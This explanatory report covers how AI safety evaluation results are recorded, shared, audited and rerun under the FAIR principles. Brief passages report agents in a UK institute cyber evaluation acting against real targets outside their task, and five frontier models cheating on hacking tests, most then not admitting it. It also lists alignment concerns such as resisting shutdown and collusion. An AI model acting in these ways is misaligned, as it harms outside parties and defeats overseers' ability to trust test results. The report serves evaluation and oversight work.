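# Making AI safety evaluation results findable, comparable and reproducible across labs

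## What an evaluation result consists of, and what the FAIR principles ask

An AI safety evaluation is a defined set of tasks that a tester gives to an AI model, with a rule for scoring what the model does. The companies that build the most capable models run these evaluations, as do government institutes and independent research groups. They publish results in different places and formats and leave out different details, so an outsider can struggle to find a result, check it or compare it with another. Scientists had the same trouble with research data, and in 2016 a large group of them published the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (usable together with other data) and reusable. Whether these principles could work for safety evaluations depends first on what an evaluation result contains.

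Suppose Model X scores 42% on a virology test. A reader learns very little from that alone. A developer may change the model behind a product name without changing the name, so the reader needs to know the snapshot, meaning the exact version that took the test. The reader also needs the test's title and version and, if possible, the items themselves. The answer format affects how to interpret the score, because guessing would earn about 25% if each item offered four answers, but nothing if the model had to write out a laboratory procedure. The prompt and tools matter too, since a model that can search the web can look up answers.

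The number of attempts can change the figure more than anything else on the list. Suppose Model X has a 42% chance of getting any item right on one try, and that the tries are independent. A tester who allows five tries, and counts an item as solved if any of them succeeds, will report 1 − 0.58⁵, or about 93%. Real items differ in difficulty, which makes the gain smaller. The score also depends on the grader, which could be an answer key, a virologist or another language model. Chance alone gives a 42% score a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 52% on a test of 100 items, and about 39% to 45% on 1,000 items. A reader also needs to know who ran the test and how human virologists did on it, because without that comparison 42% could be harmless or alarming.

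These details change in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave AI agents internet access in one of its hacking evaluations to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real targets outside their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the design of the evaluations before resuming most of the work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anyone comparing a cyber score from before the pause with a later one needs to know what the agents could reach in each case.

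### What the tests look for, and who runs them

The virology test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, whatever it is able to do. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) drew this distinction in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Their dangerous capabilities include hacking, deception, manipulation, acquiring weapons, building other AI systems and escaping the developer's control. For alignment, they proposed checking, among other things, whether a model pursues goals that nobody gave it, resists being shut down or colludes with other AI systems. Their rule of thumb is that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Releasing such a model would require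 strong controls against misuse and strong evidence from alignment evaluations that it behaves as intended.

The same tasks can produce both kinds of finding. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that the AI Security Institute had checked whether five leading models would cheat in its hacking tests. Every one of them did, and most did not own up when questioned. This is a finding about behaviour, but it also affects how capability scores should be interpreted, because a task solved by cheating is poor evidence of hacking skill. An average score does not show which tasks were solved by cheating, but the item-level data, which record the model's answer and score for each item, may.

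Shevlane and colleagues expected evaluations to come from a developer's own staff, outside researchers with access to the model, and independent auditors. They thought the developer's own tests were irreplaceable because its staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it. Governments have since begun evaluating models too. The UK institute dates from November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries. It also notes that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not let the institute test their new models. When no outsider can test a model before release, the developer's own results are the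 only ones available at that point.

Where a result appears depends on who produced it. Developers publish theirs in the model report, also called a system card, that accompanies a release. Institutes and independent groups publish in papers and on their own websites. For example, the AI Security Institute announced on its site that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent Chinese models with downloadable weights, perform on cyber tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Someone compiling the safety record of DeepSeek V4-Pro would have to know to check the institute's site.

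In the scheme proposed by Shevlane and colleagues, worrying evaluation results can lead a developer to delay or pause a training run, hold back a release or add safeguards to it, or protect the model better against theft, and the developer reports the results to outsiders. Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models, argued in an early essay calling for a "science of evals" that the methods of the time were not reliable enough to support such decisions, especially if a company contested one in court. The essay suggested following the example of aircraft testing. A reader objected in the comments that an aircraft maker has to show that a plane can fly at least a certain distance, while a safety evaluator often wants to show that a model can do no more than a certain amount, which is far harder to establish. If Model X scores 42% under one set of conditions, it might score higher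 with better prompts or more attempts, so a reader who has to make a decision needs to know the conditions as well as the score.

### The FAIR principles

Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016), in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, started from a similar problem in biology. They imagined a researcher who wants to compare a dataset on how genes behave in an infectious organism with other people's data. The researcher needs to know where those data are, whether a search can filter them by species and tissue, what format they come in, and whether there is permission to use them. Finding this out often took weeks or months of specialist work. Wilkinson and colleagues blamed careless description and storage, since the technology to do better already existed. The principles came out of a 2014 workshop in Leiden, and a working group refined them before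 publication.

FAIR differs from similar efforts in its emphasis on use by machines. A program that finds an unfamiliar file should be able to determine what the file is, whether it is useful for the task and whether the licence allows its use, and then act accordingly. For safety evaluations, software would be able to gather every virology score for every model without a person reading hundreds of model reports.

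Under the four letters stand more detailed principles, which UK Data Service's *FAIR data principles* lists in full. Much of their weight falls on metadata, the structured information that describes a result. These bear most directly on the invented score:

| Principle | What it would mean for the 42% |
|---|---|
| A unique and persistent identifier (F1) | A permanent code for the result, and others for the test version and the model snapshot |
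| Rich metadata (F2, R1) | Prompt, tools, attempts, grader, number of items and date, each in its own field |
| An entry in a searchable index (F4) | A search for "virology" or "Model X" finds the result |
| Retrieval by a standard method that can include a login (A1.2) | An approved researcher can fetch the items and the model's answers |
| Metadata that outlast the data (A2) | The description stays available after the developer withdraws the items |
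| Shared language and vocabularies (I1, I2) | "Attempt" and "solved" mean the same in every laboratory's records |
| A clear licence (R1.1) | Others know whether they may reanalyse or republish the answers |
| Detailed provenance (R1.2) | The record names who ran the test, with which software, and where the items came from |

GO FAIR, an initiative that promotes the FAIR principles, calls the requirement for persistent identifiers arguably the most important of them, because the rest are hard to achieve without it. Names are a poor substitute because one organisation can have several. The US government's evaluation centre was known as CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026, its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI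 development* (2026). A search under one name can easily miss results filed under the other.

Data can be FAIR without being open. GO FAIR's *What is the difference between “FAIR data” and “Open data”* says the A stands for "accessible under well defined conditions", and accepts privacy, national security and competitiveness as possible reasons to keep data from the public. From the start, Wilkinson and colleagues counted sensitive data as having a high degree of FAIRness if the owner published a rich description of them and clear rules for requesting access, even if the data stayed closed. This makes FAIR attractive for a virology test, because its items may be hazardous and publishing them may spoil the test. A developer could still publish the number of items, the settings and the terms on which others may apply to see more.

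The same tolerance is a weakness for safety, because GO FAIR lets owners decide whether to advertise that their data exist at all. A biologist who keeps quiet about a dataset mostly loses citations, but a developer might have good commercial reasons to keep quiet about a bad result, and the FAIR principles don't prevent it.

Wilkinson and colleagues also stated that the principles are not a standard and prescribe no format or technology. A data owner can adopt some of them now and others later. This makes it easier to start, but two laboratories can both follow FAIR and still produce incompatible records unless they agree on the fields. *Every Eval Ever (2026)*, a common format and public collection for evaluation results, is one attempt to define those fields.

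*Toward Total Recall (2025)* describes the benefit of structured metadata as a long-standing but untested assumption. It found that search systems retrieved scientific datasets significantly better once the descriptions followed standard templates. This is good evidence that structured metadata makes data more findable (the F in FAIR), but weaker evidence that it makes data more reusable (the R), since people can find a dataset and still be unable to use it.

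### From data to software and models

An evaluation result depends on the data, the model and the harness, which is the software that sends the test items to the model and scores the answers. Wilkinson and colleagues meant the FAIR principles to cover software and other research products as well as data, but later groups found they had to rewrite parts of the principles.

The main difficulty with software is that it keeps changing and depends on other software. *Introducing the FAIR Principles for research software* (Barker, Chue Hong and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a rule that every version gets its own identifier, and that components can have theirs. It also split the R in FAIR into usable, meaning the software runs, and reusable, meaning others can understand it, modify it and build on it. Under these rules, "we used the standard harness" would not adequately describe how Model X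 got its 42%, because it doesn't identify the version.

Ravi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2022), in *FAIR principles for AI models*, did the same for trained models, with tests that a model passes or fails. They applied the tests to three versions of a small model that locates peaks in X-ray images of materials. A model counts as accessible if others can download it or call it over a network, and its metadata should remain discoverable even when the model is gone. A commercial model that customers reach only through the developer's servers could pass that test but would fail others. The findability test requires the published record to include the trained model itself, and the reusability test requires it to name the training data. Developers of closed models normally release neither the model nor that information. Huerta, Blaiszik and colleagues (2022), in *FAIR for AI*, complained more generally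 that the field had few simple guidelines and no consistent measure of whether anyone had applied the principles well.

### Reproducing, replicating and comparing

Checking the 42% at a second laboratory could mean several things, and fields use the terms for them inconsistently. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) found that some fields use "reproduce" for what others call "replicate". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to computing papers whose results others have confirmed. It used the two words the other way round from most of science until it swapped them in 2020 (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020), so the meaning of the word on a badge depends on whether the badge was awarded before or after the change.

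Both bodies now broadly use "reproducing" to mean getting the same result with the original materials. In the weak form of reproducing an evaluation, the second laboratory applies the same grading rule to Model X's stored answers and checks whether the score is again 42%, which requires no access to the model. In the strong form, it puts the same items to the same snapshot again, through the same harness and at the same settings. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the new score should be close to 42% but not identical. FAIR helps most with reproduction, because reproduction depends largely on having the right materials and knowing which ones they are. But if the developer has retired the snapshot, nobody will be able to run it, even though the metadata identifies it precisely.

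Replicating means reaching the same finding with new materials. The second laboratory writes its own virology questions, builds its own harness and checks whether Model X still does about as well against human virologists as it did on the first test. The percentages don't have to match, since the new questions may be harder. Replication costs more because virologists must be paid to write the questions, but it suits hazardous subjects because the first laboratory doesn't have to share its own. The first laboratory does have to describe clearly the ability it meant to measure, which it can do in rich metadata.

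Two laboratories can agree on a wrong score. If both use a grader that rewards confident but wrong protocols, they will agree on an inflated one. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, a study of how to test image models, write that FAIR governs the form of evaluation materials "but not their meaning". A benchmark can follow all four principles and fail to measure the ability in its title. *From FAIR to AI-FAIR Metadata-First Infrastructure for AI-Enabled Science (2026)*, which extends the principles to data for AI-based research, warns that metadata about format and structure do not establish scientific validity. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology (2025)*, a rating scheme for scientific benchmarks, gives a benchmark's dataset one point for each FAIR principle it follows and rates on a separate scale whether the metric captures performance at all.

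Most readers of model reports want to compare models, which is the use that FAIR guarantees least. Suppose one laboratory gives Model X five attempts and a search tool and reports 42%, while another gives Model Y a single attempt with no tools and reports 35%. Even if both published exemplary records, a reader would not know which model has more knowledge of virology. Benitez Pereira and colleagues trace valid comparison to the Common Task Framework, in which every competitor works from the same public training data and a referee scores all of them on a hidden test set. Those scores are comparable because everyone accepted the same rules before the test began. Good metadata would show that Model X had a search tool and four more attempts than Model Y, but someone would have to run Model Y again to learn how it would have done under the same conditions.

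## Recording results: metadata schemas and public registries

To share evaluation results, laboratories need a schema, which is an agreed set of fields, and a public place to keep the records. *Every Eval Ever* provides both. Its repository is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. By May 2026 it held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks (tests that many groups use to compare models), which contributors had gathered from 31 reporting formats. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion project that joins these records to descriptions of the models and benchmarks and shows readers which details are missing. Both projects come from EvalEval, a coalition of evaluation researchers.

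### Inside a record

Each record is a small text file in JSON, a format that programs can read, and covers one run of an evaluation on one model. Here is a shortened record for Model X's invented 42% on a virology test, with "Lab A" as the developer:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "virology-test/lab-a_model-x/1780000000",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1780000000",
  "source_metadata": {
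    "source_type": "documentation",
    "source_organization_name": "Lab A",
    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "inspect_ai", "version": "unknown" },
  "model_info": {
    "name": "Model X",
    "id": "lab-a/model-x-2026-05-01",
    "inference_platform": "lab-a"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [ {
    "evaluation_name": "Virology test",
    "source_data": {
      "dataset_name": "Virology test v2",
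      "source_type": "other"
    },
    "score_details": { "score": 0.42 },
    "metric_config": {
      "metric_name": "Accuracy",
      "min_score": 0.0,
      "max_score": 1.0,
      "score_type": "continuous",
      "lower_is_better": false
    },
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": { "temperature": 1.0 }
    }
  } ]
}
```

The source block shows that Lab A tested its own model. It also distinguishes scores taken directly from a run from those a contributor copied from a paper or leaderboard, which are marked "documentation". The model block gives the snapshot and how the tester accessed it, either through an online service or with software on the tester's own computers. *Every Eval Ever* records the access method because the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can produce different answers when different companies serve them.

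The generation settings control how the model writes its answers. Temperature, for example, sets how random they are. For an agent test, the settings can also cover the agent's tools and its sandbox, the closed-off computer environment in which it works. Contributors leave out any setting they don't know, and the software does not fill in a default. Lab A's record gives the temperature but not the number of attempts. The record is still valid, even though extra attempts can raise a score substantially.

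The metric definition helps prevent readers from misinterpreting the score. A score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity test, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test, where higher is better. Two scores with the same label can also be calculated differently. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is 5.47 for Llama-2-7B when the calculation averages over tokens (word fragments) and 8.79 when it averages over whole words. If a language model graded the answers, the record can identify that model and include its grading instructions.

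An optional companion file holds the question, reference answer, response and score for each item. For agents, it also holds the full transcript, including tool calls. The main record stores the file's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The format requires the input for every item, so a lab with hazardous questions would have to withhold the whole file or fill it with placeholders.

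OpenEval, another public repository, organises its data by test item. Each entry contains a question, the models' responses to it, statistics about those responses and a link to the experiment they came from. The project argues that people need data at this level of detail to design benchmarks, check whether a test is valid and study evaluation itself.

*Every Eval Ever* gives an example of such a study, using item response theory. This method from educational testing estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is at the same time. In its simplest version, a model with ability θ has the following chance of answering an item of difficulty b:

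P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and a model one unit above it has about a 73% chance. The team fitted this relationship to the answers of 69 models on 198 hard science questions from GPQA Diamond, and of 46 models on 63 word puzzles from Wordle Arena. The puzzles were generally harder and varied more in difficulty, so they should distinguish strong models from weak ones for longer. Average scores could not have shown this. Item-level data might also show whether Model X's 42% came from textbook knowledge or from troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The troubleshooting ability would probably be more useful to an attacker.

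### Partial records and conflicting results

Only seven top-level fields are required: the schema version, an identifier, the record's creation time, the source, the harness, the model and the results. Even the test date is optional. Stricter requirements would have excluded many existing results whose settings nobody can now recover.

The team added a field to the schema only if at least one existing framework or published result reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to report it in future. These conditions favour details that testers already record. For example, if no framework or published result reported the hours testers spent improving their prompts, the schema would have no field for that time, however much it affected the score. A contributor could still record it in a free-form field for extra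 details, but software could not reliably find it there.

*Every Eval Ever* gives each run a random identifier. The alternative was a fingerprint, a code computed from the model, the benchmark and the settings, so that identical runs would get identical codes. But with so many settings missing, two different runs could easily get the same fingerprint, and one of them would be discarded as a duplicate. Random identifiers avoid this, but true duplicates remain in the collection, and anyone who analyses it has to find them. The submission software warns about likely duplicates but doesn't reject them.

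Accepted results never change. To fix a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the maintainers link the two. A retracted record stays in place with a flag and a short reason, so that people can still repeat earlier analyses. When results conflict, the registry keeps both. LLaMA 65B, an early model from Meta, scored 63.7% on the general-knowledge test MMLU with one harness and 48.8% with another, and both records are valid because each lists the harness used.

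If a developer contests a result, the maintainers can mark it as disputed, but they do not rule on which of two defensible runs is correct. Nobody had disputed a record when the team described this procedure, so it remains untested. The procedure could matter a good deal for safety results, because it would let a developer attach an objection to an unwelcome score but not remove the score.

Few testers would retype their logs, so the project supplies converters for three common harnesses: HELM from Stanford, lm-eval-harness from the non-profit EleutherAI, and Inspect AI from the UK's AI Security Institute. Volunteers have added converters for public leaderboards. The team estimates that rerunning everything in the repository would cost between $4,000 with very cheap models and $370,000 with expensive ones, and considers the lower figure unrealistic. Even the higher figure leaves out the cost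 of agents, repeated runs and human graders.

A record of a run does not explain what the test was for, but two other kinds of document help with this. Croissant is a standard format for describing machine-learning datasets, so it can describe the file of test items. Its open design process served as a model for *Every Eval Ever*. A benchmark card sets out the test's purpose, subject matter, scoring method and limitations. Evaluation Cards takes its benchmark cards from Auto-BenchmarkCards, in which a language model drafts each card from the benchmark's paper and web pages. A further step checks the facts in the draft, but it cannot catch important omissions.

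### Matching names and placing scores

A program that compares text would treat "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as three separate models, although they refer to the same model or to versions of it. The Evaluation Cards software looks each name up in a table of known aliases. If it finds no exact match, it ignores capitals and punctuation and tries again. It then strips a short list of suffixes that mark compressed or reformatted copies of a model. If a name still has no match, the software leaves it unchanged and passes it on for human review.

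The software stores a model's snapshot date in a separate field. It splits "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" into the model "gpt-4o" and the variant "2024-11-20", so a user can select every snapshot of a model or just one.

Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names of each kind by hand. The software had handled 98.3% of model names correctly, 86.7% of metric names and 77.4% of benchmark names. These figures may be optimistic, since the team refined its matching rules on the same collection. Errors in benchmark names distort later comparisons, because merging two tests can make laboratories that ran different tests appear to disagree, and splitting one test in two can hide a real disagreement.

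Each score then gets an address with up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite that bundles several benchmarks together, the benchmark, a split (a subset of its items) and the metric. A claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH", a set of mathematics problems, becomes:

MATH family → Artificial Analysis → MATH-500 → advanced maths → accuracy

This prevents readers from comparing a score on the advanced problems with a score on the whole set. The software also labels averages over a bundle as summaries so they do not count as results on a separate benchmark.

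### What the audits found

Evaluation Cards computes four signals from the combined records. In June 2026 the collection held 101,955 results on 5,816 models, and Reuel and colleagues reported these totals, where an entry means one model's result on one benchmark path with one metric:

| Signal | Rule | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Flags an entry without a temperature or a limit on output length; agent tests need further details | 48,698 of 50,461 entries flagged (96.5%) |
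| Completeness | Average share of 28 documentation fields with a value, for each benchmark | Median of 10.7% across 635 benchmarks |
| Provenance | Shows who reported a score and whether anyone else did | One reporting party for 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs |
| Comparability | Flags scores that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range | 94 of 181 multi-organisation groups flagged (51.9%) |

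For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside group had reported results. The outside groups' records had, on average, 16.6% of the basic fields needed for a rerun filled in, compared with 0.0% for the developers' records.

*Every Eval Ever* measured how often its records fill in each field, using two weightings. When each of the 31 formats counts equally, records include the temperature 23% of the time and the inference platform (the service that ran the model) 27% of the time. When each record counts equally, the platform is blank or unknown in more than 98% of cases, because a few very large sources omit it. Records always include the model's name, but they include the number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate only 30% of the time.

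The comparability figure covers a small part of the collection. About 900 pairs have more than one reporting party, and 7.2% of those show a gap above the threshold. The 51.9% figure applies to the 181 groups in which several organisations had scores on the same metric. The threshold is also not adjusted for chance, which can easily make two identical runs of a 100-item test differ by more than five points.

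Some of the gaps are too wide to be explained by chance. Reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, one organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models under the same name.

### What a blank field means

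The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* treats an undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that model providers identified the platform only 2% of the time. A blank registry field does not show that a developer deliberately withheld a detail, or even that it failed to report it. The developer may have reported the temperature setting in a PDF appendix, and whoever copied the headline scores into the registry may have left it out.

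This probably happens often. About 71% of the runs in *Every Eval Ever* come from alphaXiv, a site built around research preprints, and papers are hard for software to read. A sample record from Reuel and colleagues shows how details get lost. It contains GPT-4o scores from HELM's public leaderboard, but it lists the harness version and platform as "unknown" and has no generation settings. HELM's run files include the temperature and length limit, and the converter for HELM can extract them. The same scores would look much better documented if they had come through the converter.

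The 0.0% for developers is also suspect. It is oddly uniform for companies with different reporting habits, but it would be easy to explain if their scores came through websites that collect results. The converter for one such site, LLM Stats, keeps the score, a link to its source, the model's price and whether the developer reported the result. *Every Eval Ever* doesn't mention generation settings in its description of the converter.

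The median completeness of 10.7% probably reflects missing benchmark cards more than poor documentation. Among the benchmarks in GPT-5's record, those with a card averaged 93% on completeness and those without one averaged 11%. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card, so the median benchmark was bound to be one without. Even a benchmark with an excellent paper would score about 11% until someone generated its card.

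Some blank fields were also harmless. The June audit required a temperature for every score, but temperature has no effect on tests that use the probability a model assigns to each possible answer. The current rule, in the EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*, drops the requirement for these tests. It checks up to eight setup items and accepts any of several fields as evidence for each.

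The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that the live collection has since grown to 134,652 entries, 78% of which leave at least one applicable item undisclosed. The fall from 96.5% does not show that reporting improved, because the rule changed. Under the new rule, a tester who leaves out more can also end up with fewer flags, because the software skips the items that apply only to agents if nothing in a record indicates that the test involved one.

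To find out how much the testers withheld, someone would have to check a random sample of blank fields against the original documents. Without that check, the audits measure only how many settings are missing from the registry. Those gaps are a serious problem for anyone who wants to rerun a test, but the share of settings that testers never published could be much smaller than the share missing from the registry.

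### Safety results, and who deposits them

Neither project publishes a count of dangerous-capability or alignment results, and the categories in Evaluation Cards make these results hard to count. A language model assigned the benchmarks to 18 categories from their names alone, and people then reviewed its choices. The "safety" category covers harm avoidance, toxicity and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and includes some hacking tests. The language model was instructed to put alignment benchmarks under "general" or "applied reasoning" instead.

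No category exists for hazardous biology or deception. CloningScenarios, which shares its name with a set of gene-cloning problems in the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, ended up under "robustness", and the reviewers judged it ambiguous and left it there. A safety researcher searching by category could therefore miss the results they want.

The registries include some safety tests. The EvalEval Coalition lists AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, and aiXamine, a suite of safety and security tests that accounts for 311 benchmarks. But the 25 benchmarks with the most runs in *Every Eval Ever* mostly test knowledge, mathematics, coding and image understanding. None focuses on a dangerous capability or on a tendency such as deceiving users.

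In the June audit, developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks. The safety figure may be low only because the collection did not yet include the safety results from developers' own model reports, so it does not establish that outsiders run most safety tests.

Some alignment tests would also fit the format badly, because the schema assumes one model per record and an alignment test may use a second model to play a user or a colleague. A maintainer commented in the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* that support for runs with several models will come later, when the schema becomes more modular.

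There is little sign that any frontier laboratory deposits its own results. In *Every Eval Ever*'s list of source organisations, Google DeepMind accounts for 108 runs, about 0.05% of the total, and OpenAI, Anthropic and government institutes do not appear. The list shows where results originated, not who uploaded them, so a volunteer may have copied even those 108 from published scores. The EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* invites all developers to submit data through their official accounts but gives no example of a laboratory that has done so.

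Hugging Face launched a separate system, Community Evals, in February 2026. The owner of a benchmark registers it by adding a file that specifies how to run the test, and the benchmark's page then gathers scores from across the site, as InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes. The scores are stored with each model. An entry needs only the dataset, the task and the score, so it can contain far less than a record in *Every Eval Ever*, though it can link to one.

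Anyone can propose a score for any model on Hugging Face, but the model's owner can close the proposal or hide the result on the model's page, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. This makes the system poorly suited to recording unfavorable results. It also suits closed models poorly, because a model needs a page on the site to receive a score. The tool that copies records from the coalition's repository to Hugging Face handles four benchmarks so far, all of which test knowledge or reasoning.

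The label "verified" beside a score means different things on different systems, so readers need to know which system applied it. On Hugging Face, it means that the evaluation ran on the company's own computing service with Inspect AI. On Evaluation Cards, it means that the data came from the submitting organisation's official account, so a laboratory could earn the checkmark for a score that nobody else has reproduced.

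### How the registries score on FAIR

On the evidence so far, the registries do best on access and worst on reuse:

| Principle | Score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Findable | Good for common benchmarks, poor for safety tests | Each run has its own identifier, and users can search by model or benchmark. Alignment and biological hazards have no categories, and few results come directly from developers. |
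| Accessible | Good, with a gap for sensitive data | Anyone can download the records, and retracted ones remain. Item-level data in the public collection are either open to everyone or absent. |
| Interoperable | Fair | Converters put results from different harnesses into one format. The software still mishandles almost a quarter of benchmark names, and tests with several models fit poorly. |
| Reusable | Poor | Only about 22% of entries disclose every setup item that applies. The top-level fields include none for a licence on the results. |

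Developers can improve much of this without publishing anything hazardous. The schema lets a contributor mark a dataset as private and leave out the item-level file, so Lab A could deposit its virology score with full settings today.

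## Versions, shared evaluation software and what reruns have found

Even with a complete record, a rerun of Model X's virology test would depend on at least eight components, and each of them can change while the test keeps its name:

| Component | What to record | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact snapshot | The developer points the product name at a newer model |
| Serving | The provider, numerical precision and longest input allowed | The provider compresses the weights to save money |
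| Items | The version and a checksum | Maintainers delete faulty questions, or software draws a different sample |
| Prompt template | The full text, with any worked examples | Someone rewords the instruction about answer format |
| Harness | The commit, a code that identifies one exact state of the software | An update changes how the software finds the answer in a reply |
| Scaffold | The tools, the agent's working loop and its limits | The agent gets a new tool or a larger budget |
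| Container (the packaged computer environment in which an agent works) | A checksum of the whole package | A rebuild installs newer libraries, or a website that a task needs disappears |
| Judge model | The snapshot and grading instructions | The judge's developer replaces it |

Serving, the way a provider runs a model for its customers, is the hardest component for an outsider to control. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government members, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A copy may perform worse than the original if it is compressed, has a bug or uses a misconfigured chat template, the markup that separates the user's words from the model's. The Network advises evaluators to try a few items first and investigate if the results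 differ substantially from published scores. This can catch a broken setup, but it also means evaluators will look harder for errors when their results differ from the developer's than when they match.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers, even though the model then always picks the most probable next token. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

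For agents, the scaffold can matter more than the model. *Every Eval Ever* includes results from CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the findings of scientific papers. With a scaffold called Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% and the older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2%. The newer model scored lower than the older one with a scaffold called CORE-Agent, at 42.2% compared with 51.1%.

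### Inspect and the other harnesses

Laboratories that share a harness at least run the same code. Inspect AI, the UK institute's open-source harness, splits an evaluation into parts that testers can change separately. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe a run of Cybench, a set of hacking problems, that illustrates each part:

- The **task** ties the other parts together and sets the limits. Each agent made ten attempts at every problem and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.
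- The **dataset** holds the items, in this case 40 problems in which the agent has to break into a system or a code and find a hidden string called a flag.
- The **solver** is the procedure that produces an answer. It can be a single prompt. For Cybench it was a loop in which the model reasoned, used a tool and read the result, with tools for running Bash commands and Python code.
- The **scorer** marked an attempt as correct if the agent submitted the right flag, and allowed any number of submissions.
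- The **sandbox** was a container running Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing.
- The **log** records what happened, including the prompts, replies, tool calls, tool outputs, errors, token counts and score.

This design makes controlled comparisons easier, because a tester can change one part and keep the rest the same. It also makes "Cybench in Inspect" an incomplete description of an evaluation, since two laboratories could run it with different solvers.

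Other harnesses have similar parts but keep different records. Stanford's HELM saves each run's specification, requests and replies, item scores and totals across several files. EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness saves a summary of each run, but saves individual answers only if the tester turns that option on. Both developed mainly around questions that take a single reply, whereas Inspect has built-in support for agents and sandboxes. Singapore's Moonshot combines benchmarks with tools for red-teaming, and companies can use it to test finished applications as well as models.

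Few testers write all their benchmark code themselves. Inspect Evals is a public collection of benchmarks in Inspect's format, hosted in the UK government's account on the code-sharing site GitHub. Contributors submit new benchmarks and fixes, which maintainers review before accepting. Sharing the code saves each laboratory from writing its own version, but it adds another source of variation, because the collection's version of a benchmark may differ from the one its designers published.

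### What happened when people reran old tests

*Every Eval Ever* tested how well shared software works in practice by rerunning fourteen HELM benchmarks on three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B. Conditions were favourable because the weights, the harness and the official results were all public. The paper compared the old and new scores item by item, matching items by a code computed from the prompt text and correct answer.

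The team could compare 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The other three involved Entity-Matching, in which a model judges whether two shop listings describe the same product. HELM draws 1,000 of these items from a larger table, using a fixed random seed that should select the same ones every time. The official run and the rerun used the same seed and source files, and their item numbers all matched, but the two runs had no items in common.

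The cause was a newer version of pandas, a data-processing library that HELM relies on. It ordered the table's rows differently, so the same random positions selected different products. Anyone who matched the items by number would have compared answers to different questions without noticing. Recording only HELM's version would not have prevented the problem, because the change was in pandas.

Pythia's official score on a test of reasoning in plain English was zero, and every recorded answer was empty. HELM had instructed the model to stop at the first line break, but each answer began with one, so the software discarded the rest. In the rerun, the answers were not empty, and the score was low but above zero. Both runs used a temperature of zero. The official run had probably gone through the hosting company Together.ai, while the rerun used Hugging Face's software on the team's own machines.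 On a dangerous-capability test, a fault like this would look like evidence that the model could not do the task.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the old and new scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. This test uses a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has a probability p of getting an item right each time, two independent runs agree on that item with probability

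p² + (1 − p)²

because they can both succeed or both fail. A model with a 4% chance on every item would produce 92% agreement, although it would almost never get the same item right twice. High agreement on a hard test is therefore weak evidence that a rerun has reproduced anything except the failures. The WikiFact runs also differed in a way that the settings did not reveal: both asked for five answers to each question, but the official records kept only one.

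Smaller differences remained on other benchmarks, mostly for Pythia, and the team could not establish why.

Harnesses can also use the same name for scores they calculate differently. For this reason, LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU with HELM but 48.8% with the version of lm-eval-harness in use at the time. HELM checked the answer letter the model wrote, while lm-eval-harness compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full text of each answer.

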